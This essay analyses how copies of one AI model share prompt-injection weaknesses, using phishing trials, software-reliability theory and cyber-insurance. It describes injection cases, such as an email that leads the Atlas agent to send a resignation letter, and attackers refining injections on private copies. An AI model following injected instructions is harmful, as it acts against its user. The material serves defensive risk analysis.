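# When Every Copy of an AI Agent Shares the Same Weakness

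## Why copies of one model differ from a workforce

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email, a web browser or a code shell. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Security writers often compare an injected agent with an employee who falls for a scam. Much of the comparison holds, since both handle messages from strangers and have powers an attacker would want to use. One difference is that a company's agents, unlike its employees, may all be copies of one model. Text that hijacks one copy may therefore also hijack the rest, and an attacker with access to the same model can check this in advance.

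### What two copies have in common

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they don't change until the developer releases a new version.

The software generates text by sampling, which means it draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. Each run normally starts from a new seed, so the same model can give different answers to the same text.

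An agent needs two further parts from its developer. The first is a system prompt, standing instructions that precede whatever the user types and describe the agent's role, rules and tools. The second is software that finds tool requests in the model's output, carries them out and adds the results to the sequence. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the agent uses the browser's own tools to open pages, click and type where the user would.

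Each running agent is an instance, or copy, of a model. Two instances are copies of the same model when their weights are identical. Everything else about them can differ, including the system prompt, the tools, the user's request, the documents in the sequence and the random draws. A fleet is all the instances run by one organisation, or by one provider's customers together.

### How an injection reaches an agent

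An injection is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no direct access to the agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates one against the Atlas browser agent. An attacker sends the user an email. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent opens the email, and the email's text joins the sequence that already holds the system prompt and the user's request. The text contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent writes and sends the letter, and never writes the out-of-office reply.

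This can happen because the model receives a single sequence, with no separate channel for orders. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as explaining that the model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. The NCSC's guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, therefore advises developers to treat a language model as "inherently confusable". In his 2024 essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared this to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the 2,600 Hz control tone, so anyone who blew it into a pay phone could call for free. A new system fixed the problem in the 1980s by moving the commands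 to a separate channel. Schneier thought this fix would not work for language models, because people want the text they supply to change what the model does.

Current models resist most injections. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to inject an agent by email had all failed. He took this as a sign that the AI labs' training makes such attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. A month later Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". These are reasons to expect fewer working injections, but they don't affect how many agents a working injection can hijack.

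### The argument in four claims

The case for thinking a fleet of copies more exposed than a workforce joins four claims, and each could be false while the others hold:

1. Employees judge the same deception differently.
2. Instances of one model share their weights.
3. One injection that works therefore works on every deployment of the model.
4. An attacker can perfect the injection on a private copy.

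Whether employees differ in how easily they are fooled is an empirical question, even if the answer seems obvious. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan, gives one reason to expect at least some employees to resist, which is that people have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop when something feels off. But if companies sent test messages to their staff and found that any given message fooled either nearly everybody or nearly nobody, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the message, and a workforce would behave much like a set of copies.

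Instances of the same AI agent almost certainly share the same weights. After an internal search for new attacks in 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent's model and sent it to all Atlas users. Two instances would be less alike than they appear if a provider ran different weights under one product name, for example during a gradual update or because large customers had versions trained on their own data.

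The claim that an injection works on every deployment is the most open to challenge of the four, because it doesn't follow from the copies having identical weights. Identical weights give identical probabilities only for an identical sequence, and a victim's sequence is never quite the same as the attacker's. Even with the same sequence, sampling can make an injection succeed on one run and fail on the next. The claim would be refuted by an injection that worked reliably for the attacker but failed on most other instances of the same model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) provides milder evidence of this kind. It describes an attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in tests with one particular user request. Since the request was the same throughout, sampling is a likely source of much of that variation.

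The agent's surroundings seem to matter at least as much. In the system card (the safety document released with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat found an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Given up to 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without those safeguards and 57.1% with them. If VentureBeat is right to call this the same attack in both settings, then the same weights can be immune in one deployment and badly exposed in another. "Every deployment" is therefore too strong, and it would be more defensible to say that the injection works with similar probability wherever the surroundings are similar.

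To perfect an attack on a private copy, an attacker needs access to the model, and the rehearsal has to improve the attack. Access is usually easy, because an attacker can download a model whose developer publishes the weights and open an account for most others. Rehearsal would be useless if injections refined on the attacker's own account worked no better against victims than first drafts, and impractical if providers reliably spotted the refining and closed the accounts. OpenAI's own testing gives some idea of the benefit. Its automated attacker proposes an injection, sends it to a simulator that runs the target agent, gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text, repeating this several times before it commits to a final attack. In a separate test against GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that a later system of this kind succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared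 with 13% for human testers. OpenAI withholds the reasoning records from outsiders and counts on that as an advantage, so its internal results probably overstate what an ordinary attacker gains.

### An exchange on Hacker News

A short argument among programmers on the forum Hacker News in May 2025 contains most of the case that copies of one model differ from a workforce, and the best replies to it. It began when a user named chillax posted Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo*, a report on the coding assistant of GitLab, a site where companies keep their software. Duo could read whatever its user could read, including private source code, and it followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a project.

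danpalmer argued that programmers should stop treating prompt injection as a bug that enough effort will fix, and treat it like "insider risk from employees". A company can train its staff but never make them immune to phishing, he said, so it builds several layers of protection around them. LegionMammal978 replied that a language model resembles "a bunch of clones of the same individual", who will all fall for the same trick every time until an update arrives.

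An attacker can find by experiment a strategy that works some percentage of the time on a particular model, then refine it "offline" until it works 99 percent of the time. Retr0id made this point in response to thaumasiotes, who had objected that "Output isn't deterministic". By "offline" Retr0id meant only that the victim cannot see the refinement happen; the attacker may well be using the provider's servers. A weaker reply, from 33hsiidhkl, was that output is deterministic for any given seed. That may be true, but it helps an attacker little, because the attacker does not choose the victim's seed.

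In a third reply, LegionMammal978 dropped the word "every" but kept the main argument. The reply argued that the same input leads to the same distribution of outputs, so an injection that works with reasonable probability for the attacker will work with the same probability on everyone else's instances, much as a disease can ruin a field of cloned plants even though each grew a little differently. This is clearly better than the original claim, but it still assumes that everyone else's instances receive the same input, which the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give reason to doubt.

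In reply, thaumasiotes argued that attacking a group of people who can be tricked works the same way. A phisher can learn that a certain lure catches one recipient in twenty and then send it to thousands. zwnow objected that employees know better than to click on phishing emails and that filters stop most of them anyway. thaumasiotes responded that NCC Group, a security consultancy and former employer, advised customers against including phishing in tests of their defences "because the success rate is 100%", though it would include phishing if they asked.

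The anecdote is one person's unverified memory, and it is unclear what counted as a success. In a test of a whole organisation, success most naturally means that at least one employee gave the testers a way in. If a company has 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of falling for the message, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, even though the average number who do is five. A 100% success rate against organisations is therefore compatible with employees who judge very differently and mostly judge well. If the anecdote is accurate, it does show that human variety gives little protection against an intruder who needs only one foothold. Variety matters when the harm grows with the number of people or agents the attacker captures.

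The difference also affects what an attacker can learn beforehand. A phisher whose lure worked on strangers at another company has only a rough estimate of how well it will work at the next one. To improve that estimate, the phisher has to write to the actual targets, any of whom may report the message. With copies of one model, the attacker can test on their own instance instead. Retr0id's remark about refining an attack out of sight describes this difference, although Retr0id was replying to the point about determinism, in a different branch of the discussion from the phishing story.

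### Whether injection is social engineering at all

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, a news report on OpenAI's work on Atlas, objects to the whole comparison with people. OpenAI had written that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", would probably never be fully solved. The Decoder called this misleading. Phishing exploits human weaknesses, such as inattention, trust and susceptibility to time pressure, that people can learn to manage better. Injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Educating users does not remove that flaw, and in The Decoder's view the comparison shifts responsibility from the company that built the model to its users.

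OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. OpenAI kept to that description in March 2026, when it reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering and compared the agent to a customer-service worker whom some callers will try to mislead. OpenAI and The Decoder differ partly because OpenAI is describing what the attacks look like, while The Decoder is describing why they succeed. The Decoder is surer of its explanation than the evidence allows, since Schneier and Raghavan hold that nobody yet knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them.

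The objection affects only the claim about employees, one of the four. If injection has nothing to do with human gullibility, then the variation in employees' judgment is the wrong standard for a fleet, and a buyer learns little from being told that the fleet is worse than a workforce. The claims about shared weights, one injection working on many deployments, and private rehearsal do not depend on that comparison. A technical explanation of the flaw makes them more plausible, because all copies of a model share its flaws. It also raises a concern that the argument about clones omits. Competing companies build their models on broadly similar architectures, so if the architecture is at fault, an organisation that buys from several companies may get the same flaw in each model, though not necessarily one that the same text can exploit.

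## How shared weakness changes the number of agents compromised

Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 targets, either employees or AI agents, and each has a 2% chance of falling for the message. On average the attacker gets 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 victims, whether the targets are all alike or all different. Their similarity affects how far the number of victims in any one attack is likely to be from 20.

At one extreme, the targets fail independently, so one target's failure gives no information about the others. The number of victims then has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of 4.4, and roughly 95% of attacks produce between 12 and 28 victims. The chance of no victims is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 600 million. At the other extreme, the targets are perfectly correlated, so the message has a 2% chance of hijacking all 1,000 and otherwise hijacks none. The average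 is still 20, but no attack produces 20 victims, and the standard deviation is 140.

The example uses the same 2% rate for employees and agents to isolate the effect of similarity among targets, although their real rates differ. It also assumes that the message reaches every target and that the attacker has not tested it. An attacker who knew beforehand which 2% of messages work would compromise all 1,000 perfectly correlated targets every time.

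### How correlation widens the spread

Failure correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), compares how often two targets fail together with how often they would do so by chance:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Here p is each target's chance of failing, and p² is the chance that both fail if they are independent. Dividing by p(1 − p) puts the result on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the two always fail together. If every pair in a group has the same correlation, the variance of the number of victims, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

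np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of targets, and p(1 − p) is the variance of one target's outcome, counting a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. If targets fail independently, these variances add up to np(1 − p) = 19.6, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4. The last factor accounts for targets failing together. For each target, each of the n − 1 others adds ρ times the variance of one target. When ρ is 1, the factor equals 1,000, so the variance is 19,600 and the standard deviation is 140.

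Because the formula multiplies ρ by n − 1, even a slight correlation has a large effect in a large group. With ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation for 1,000 targets rises from 4.4 to 14.7.

Copies of one model probably fall between the extremes, since sampling and differences in surroundings can spare some copies from an injection that hijacks others. Suppose 4% of injections can work, and each of these has a 50% chance of hijacking any given copy. A copy's overall chance of failing is still 0.04 × 0.5 = 2%. Two copies fail together with probability 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1%, which is 25 times the 0.04% that independence would give. The correlation between their failures is (0.01 − 0.0004) / 0.0196, or about 0.49. On average, 96 of every 100 attacks hijack no copies, and the other four hijack about 500 copies each.

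The same p and ρ can describe a very different situation. Suppose that 1% of injections hijack every copy and that each of the other 99% has a 1% chance of hijacking any given copy. The average is again 20 and the correlation about 0.49, but now almost every attack hijacks some copies, usually around ten.

| Case | ρ | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
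| Independent targets | 0 | 4.4 | almost 100% |
| 4% of injections work, each on about half the copies | 0.49 | 98 | 4% |
| 1% work on all copies, the rest on about ten | 0.49 | 99 | almost 100% |
| All or none | 1 | 140 | 2% |

The average and the correlation therefore determine the spread, but not how often an attacker compromises at least one agent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) raises a similar doubt about using one correlation figure for computer programs, and replaces that figure with a function whose value can vary by input.

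### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee studied a way to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, the chance of two failing at once would be the product of their separate chances, which is tiny for good programs. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this estimate is generally too low, even if the teams never communicate.

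Their function θ(x) is the chance that input x defeats a version drawn at random from all those that programmers might write. Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives E[θ], the chance that a random version fails on a random input. Now draw two versions separately and give both the same input x. For that input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and rearranging gives

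P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. The difference arises because both coins face the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

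For prompt injection, the input is the attacker's message and the version is the target that receives it, so θ is the probability that a given message compromises a target. E[θ] is then p, and Var(θ) equals ρp(1 − p). In the independent case, every message has a θ of 0.02. In the all-or-none case, 2% of messages have a θ of 1 and the rest have a θ of 0. Failure correlation therefore measures how much messages differ in the share of targets they compromise. If some lures are more convincing than others, employees' failures are also positively correlated, even when each person decides alone, so a workforce is not fully independent either. How close it comes to independence depends on how much of the variation lies between lures and how much between people.

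A low failure rate does not show that versions fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. A single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would need five versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it needs seventeen in their model. They made up the distribution behind these numbers for illustration, since they had little data on real programs. If some inputs cause more than half of all versions to fail, adding versions makes the majority vote less reliable on those inputs.

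### Versions built by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that programmers build by deliberately different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. For a given input, one version of each kind fails with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

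P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two versions built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the 1,000 agents run on two models, 500 on each. Every copy of the first model is hijacked by the same 2% of messages, and every copy of the second by a different 2%. Each agent still has a 2% chance of failing, but two agents on different models never fail together. Their correlation is −0.0004 / 0.0196, or about −0.02, the lowest possible value when p is 2%. When failures are rare, negative correlation improves only slightly on independence, because two independent agents would fail together on only 0.04% of messages, so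 nearly all the benefit of a second model comes from removing positive correlation.

Both theories describe an average over versions that might have been drawn, but a company that buys two models has one particular pair. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) addresses how to predict the behavior of a specific pair. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs even when the average pair does not, or their failures may overlap much more than average. The only way to know is to test both models on the same attacks. Later repairs can also change the overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Similarly, if AI developers all trained their models against the same public collections of injections,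 the attacks that still worked might be ones that every developer had missed.

### Attackers who need one victim and attackers who need many

As the 100-person company example showed, variety gives little protection against an intruder who needs only one foothold. A monoculture, a population whose members share the same weakness, can give more. Suppose that all 1,000 agents can open the same confidential file, and that an attacker wants only that file. If each agent has an independent 2% chance of failing, the attacker is practically certain to succeed. With perfectly correlated failures, an untested message would succeed only 2% of the time, which makes the identical copies about 50 times safer against this kind of theft.

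A reader commenting on Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* made the same point about ordinary computers. The reader argued that if an attacker wants to extract data, a mixture of platforms may be slightly easier to attack than a single one, because a flaw in any of them is enough.

As the example with two models shows, splitting agents across more models makes a successful attack more likely but reduces the number of agents it hijacks. With one model, the attacker has a 2% chance of hijacking 1,000 agents. With two models that share no weakness, the attacker has a 4% chance of hijacking 500. With ten such models, the attacker would have a 20% chance of hijacking 100, and with fifty, the attacker would hijack 20 every time. The average number of hijacked agents is 20 in every case. An organisation that could survive losing 100 agents but not 500 should prefer ten models to two,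 while one that could not survive losing any should prefer a single model.

The second organisation soon loses its advantage if the attacker can keep trying. After 50 messages, each with an independent 2% chance of hijacking the whole fleet, the probability that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Using one model protects a secret only if the defender notices the failed attempts and responds, or if each attempt takes the attacker a lot of money or effort. If the attacker can test messages in private, the advantage may disappear.

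Shared weakness helps attackers who need many agents to fail at once. Someone who wants to disrupt a payment system, for example, may need to compromise several hundred. If each agent has a 2% chance of failing, an attack will practically never compromise that many independent agents, but one attack in 50 will do so if the agents all fail together. Shared weakness doesn't change the average earnings of someone who steals a small sum from each hijacked agent's user.

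### Who bears the total loss

A person who uses one agent has little reason to care about ρ, because that agent has a 2% chance of falling for the message whatever the value of ρ. The correlation matters to whoever pays for all the failures together, such as the company that runs the fleet, a bank that refunds its customers, or an insurer.

If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 2% chance in any year of claiming $1 million because its agent was hijacked, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year. If the claims are independent, a fund of $40 million will almost never run out. If they are perfectly correlated, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 49 years out of 50, and the fund will fall $960 million short in the other. To cover all the claims in that year, the insurer needs access to about $1 billion, and investors expect payment for putting that money at risk. At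 5% a year, the payment would be about $50 million, two and a half times the expected claims, and the insurer would have to recover it through premiums. Correlation therefore more than triples the cost of insuring these companies, even though the average loss stays the same.

Insurers normally reduce risk by selling more policies, but correlation between claims limits how far this works. As the number of policies grows, the standard deviation per policy shrinks towards zero if claims are independent, but never falls below the square root of ρp(1 − p) if they are correlated. Even when ρ is only 0.01, with an average of 2% of policies having a claim, this minimum is 1.4% of all policies.

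When losses rise faster than the number of failures, correlation increases the average loss too. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk*, modelled computer networks in which machines with the same software fail together and then wait for repair. Suppose that staff can clean up 20 hijacked agents a day. If 20 agents fail, each waits half a day on average, for a total of 10 agent-days. If 1,000 fail at once, each waits 25 days on average, for a total of 25,000 agent-days. This happens in only 2% of attacks, so the expected downtime is 500 agent-days, which is still about 50 times as much as in the independent case. Uniform software also has benefits, such as compatibility, and Chen, Kataria and Krishnan set out the conditions under which diversity is worth its cost.

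Böhme (2005) argued in *Cyber-Insurance Revisited* that the structure of the IT market might prevent a proper market for cyber-insurance from forming. His slides for the paper attributed the correlation of claims to market concentration, and the concentration partly to the low cost of making one more copy of a program. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) separated correlation among the computers inside one firm from correlation across firms. The same distinction matters for agents. If all of one company's agents fail together, that company has a strong reason to buy insurance, and an insurer can offer it as long as other companies' agents fail at other times. If the companies all run the same model, an injection that works at one may work at the rest, so the insurer can no longer count on their agents failing at different times.

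Insurers' recent statements about AI mostly concern this second kind of correlation. In November 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, he thought it could not absorb an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". According to Marketing AI Institute, the large insurer Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients.

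Governments have sometimes taken on losses that insurers would not. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that no insurer in the 1950s would cover unlimited liability for a nuclear accident, which led the US Congress to pass the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a similar federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses.

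The likelihood of such losses is unclear. In August 2026 Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that insurers had little historical claims data on losses from AI and found the risks hard to price. Some of the warnings also come from companies with something to sell, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which estimated in July 2026 that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) noted that some in the industry considered such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to promote new AI insurance. A provider's server failure or a faulty update could also cause a thousand claims at once, and unlike an injection, it would reach every customer without an attacker having to deliver anything.

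A November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen supports the concern that models from different suppliers may share flaws. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), the researchers pointed to similar architectures, data and decision logic. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* stated the conclusion more strongly, reporting that diversification gives companies a false sense of security. The study drew on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, so it is better evidence of what experts fear than of how often different models fail together.

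Littlewood and Miller's formula suggests that two agents on different models fail together no more often than two agents on the same model do, averaged over the two models, because the average of θ_Aθ_B can never exceed the mean of the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². A company that assumes its suppliers' models fail independently may badly underestimate its chance of losing both. But using both does not make mass failure more likely than using one or the other would, on average.

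## How differently employees respond to the same deception

Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The results show whether employees react differently to the same message. Two trials are large enough to separate differences between employees from differences between emails.

For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees, who knew it sometimes ran such exercises but did not know about the study. Employees clicked on 5.67% of all the emails sent, and on 4.14% they went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake website.

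Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly exercises in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The exercises covered 19,789 employees and used ten lures, or cover stories. The lure an employee received in a given month was chosen at random, and clicking the link counted as a failure. The average failure rate across the ten lures was 12.6%, more than twice the logistics company's click rate. However, two thirds of the logistics company's participants saw a warning above each fake email. The third who saw none clicked on about 10%, which is closer to the medical centre's rate.

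### How much depends on the lure

At UC San Diego Health, a message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of its recipients, and one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. A notice of a traffic violation fooled 18.6% and a new dress code 27.7%, while five other messages each fooled between 7.6% and 10.3%. The subject alone does not explain these differences, because a message about enrolling for benefits, a topic close to vacation policy, fooled only 7.6%.

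As Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, differences of this size make employees' failures correlated. If the ten lures are equally likely, the failure rate has a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points, which gives a failure correlation of about 0.08. In a group of 1,000 such employees, the number who fail would have a standard deviation of about 95, compared with about 10 if they failed independently.

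Employees' responses are therefore far from independent, but they are much further from the extreme where either everyone falls for a message or no one does. Even the vacation message failed to fool 69% of its recipients. The correlation of 0.08 is also specific to these ten lures, which were chosen by the hospital rather than by real attackers. It would have been lower if the ten lures had been about equally effective, and higher if one of them had been irresistible.

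Some employees who did not click never read the message, so their not clicking shows nothing about their judgment. The hospital's data exclude anyone who never logged in to the email system during the study, but not people who ignored a particular email. Click rates may therefore make employees look both more careful and more varied in their judgment than they are.

### How much depends on the person

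If employees differed greatly in gullibility, the same few people would fail again and again, making repeat failures more common than chance predicts. The table compares the hospital's results with a rough estimate of what would have happened if every employee had had the average chance of falling for each lure.

| Exercises failed | Employees at UC San Diego Health | If all were equally gullible |
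| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 56% | about 65% |
| At least two | 25.9% | about 25% |
| At least three | 9.8% | about 5% |
| At least four | 3.5% | under 1% |

Employees differ in how easily they are deceived. More of them avoided every lure than would be expected by chance, and several times more than expected failed four or more. One person failed every exercise. The spread in these counts implies that employees' personal failure rates have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, roughly the same as the lures'. The logistics company's figures also suggest that employees differ, though less strongly. About 10% of its employees clicked on two or more emails, compared with the 8% or so expected if everyone who saw the same kind of warning had been equally gullible.

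Differences between lures and lasting differences between employees each account for only about 8% of the variance in the hospital's results. The remaining four fifths or more comes from whatever made one person fall for one lure on a given day. The employee may have been expecting a document to sign, or been in a hurry. Hundreds of employees avoided seven lures and then fell for the eighth. "Diverse judgment" is therefore a slightly misleading description of what protects a workforce. Some employees are reliably more careful than others, but most of the variety is closer to luck, so a company could not eliminate its risk by finding and retraining the gullible ones.

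Some of the lasting differences follow age and job. Lain and colleagues found that employees aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to click. Shop staff who mostly used one specialised program clicked more often than office workers, and more often than team leaders who rarely used a computer. Men and women did not differ once the researchers took their jobs into account. Employees who all do similar work may therefore respond more alike than those at the company studied, which employed everyone from accountants to logistics staff.

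Training did little to change this. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and those in the training groups received it whenever they failed. On average, they failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. At the logistics company, employees sent to a voluntary training page after a failure later did worse than the others, with 3,593 clicks against 3,087. In a questionnaire, many of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, which may be part of the reason. Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller trial by Lain's group in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned employees of the consequences of failing again.

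Warnings had a much larger effect. The logistics company's employees clicked 3,964 times when they saw no warning, 1,427 times when they saw a short one and 1,289 times when they saw a detailed one. The benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the company put the warnings only on its own fake emails, so employees could have learned to associate them with exercises. Employees who rely on the same warning system also share its weaknesses. If an attacker finds a message that the system does not flag, none of the recipients will be warned.

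### Which human defences people share

Schneier and Raghavan's essay describes three layers of human resistance to deception. Instinct gives people a sense of what is normal and makes them especially careful when a loss would be large or irreversible. Social learning adds norms and memories of who has kept their word and who has cheated. Institutions add procedures, required approvals and a manager to ask. The interruption reflex draws on all three layers, since a person has to know what is normal before something can feel off. In the essay's example, someone who poses as a bank manager or the head of security to get the contents of a restaurant's cash drawer has "only a slim chance of success".

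Schneier and Raghavan argue from everyday examples, without measurements. Their estimate seems reasonable for a request to hand over cash, but the vacation message shows that it does not extend to small requests that look routine. Clicking a link about vacation policy is ordinary office work, so little about it would trigger the reflex.

The layers also differ in how much they vary between employees. People share most of their instincts, including some that an attacker can use. Social learning varies more because it depends on each person's history, though colleagues in one country and one company will have learned many of the same lessons. Procedures vary least because they are meant to make everyone act alike. They protect every employee against requests that break the rules but leave them all vulnerable to one that appears to follow the rules. Everyone presumably has the interruption reflex,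 but the point at which it stops someone seems to vary a great deal between people and from day to day. A large share of the hospital's results is explained by neither the lure nor the person, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

### One script in many restaurants

The essay mentions a telephone scammer who targeted fast-food workers in the 1990s and 2000s. His calls are an example of an attacker using one script on many people who have never met. According to the Kentucky Court of Appeals judgment in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (Acree, 2009), the caller posed as a police officer investigating a theft and persuaded restaurant staff to strip-search employees. Some of the calls led to sexual assaults. Between 1994 and 2004, the hoax succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. A 2004 Lawrence Journal-World report, *Strip-search hoax creates headaches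 for restaurants*, lists Taco Bell, Wendy's, Burger King and Applebee's among the other targets. According to WHAS11, a Louisville television station, he called dozens of restaurants in as many as 30 states.

Nobody seems to have established how many calls the caller made, so his success rate is unknown. Thirty successes at McDonald's could be half of 60 calls or 1% of 3,000. Overlawyered's *strip search hoax*, a post on a legal blog, claims that he would call dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him, but gives no source. Wendy's acknowledged incidents at four restaurants around Boston in February 2004, and ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* describes a police search for a man who had called three Wendy's near Boston in a single day. These clusters might suggest that the script worked on most managers who heard it. They might equally have arisen because managers who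 hung up on a strange call had little reason to report it.

The judgment details how several people responded to the same caller, who telephoned a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. Donna Summers, an assistant manager, believed him and searched an 18-year-old employee, Louise Ogborn. At the caller's request, Summers brought in a cook, Jason Bradley, to guard Ogborn. Bradley spoke to the caller, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work. The caller asked for Summers's fiancé instead, who obeyed him for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted Ogborn. After the fiancé left, Summers handed the telephone to Tom Simms, a maintenance worker. Simms and several colleagues recognised the call as a fraud, and it ended. QSRweb's *McDonald's opens defense in strip-search trial* (2007) reported that Bradley and Simms both told the jury they knew from common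 sense that forcing an employee to undress was wrong.

The caller asked four people to search or guard Ogborn. Two obeyed and two refused. For most of the three hours, this difference in judgment did not help her, because the caller needed only one willing person at a time. Bradley had doubts and refused to take part, but he raised no alarm, and the caller asked for someone else. Simms also had doubts, and the attack ended because he and his colleagues acted on them.

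The people who obeyed had weaknesses in common. The expert witnesses agreed that the hoax worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. McDonald's had also trained its staff to cooperate with the police, so the caller's demand seemed to fit a procedure that every restaurant shared. He usually dealt with managers, whom a doubtful employee would normally ask for advice.

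He could also reuse the script for ten years because a failed or exposed call at one restaurant did not alert the next one. Acree wrote that McDonald's legal department knew about the hoaxes, and that the evidence supported two conclusions: management had deliberately chosen not to warn restaurants, and a proper warning would have prevented further hoaxes from succeeding. McDonald's disputed this in a statement that appeared in ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, saying that it had given managers guidance about hoax calls before 2004 and that its manual forbade staff to search anyone. The jury found against McDonald's, and the appeal court upheld Ogborn's award in full. If the jury was right, one companywide warning would have protected the restaurants better than ten years of varied human judgment did.

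### Which attacks variety stops

The hospital's figures confirm that variety among employees does little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. If even the weakest lure were sent to 100 people who decide independently, it would fool at least one of them 84% of the time. The vacation message would fool at least one person 97% of the time if it were sent to only ten.

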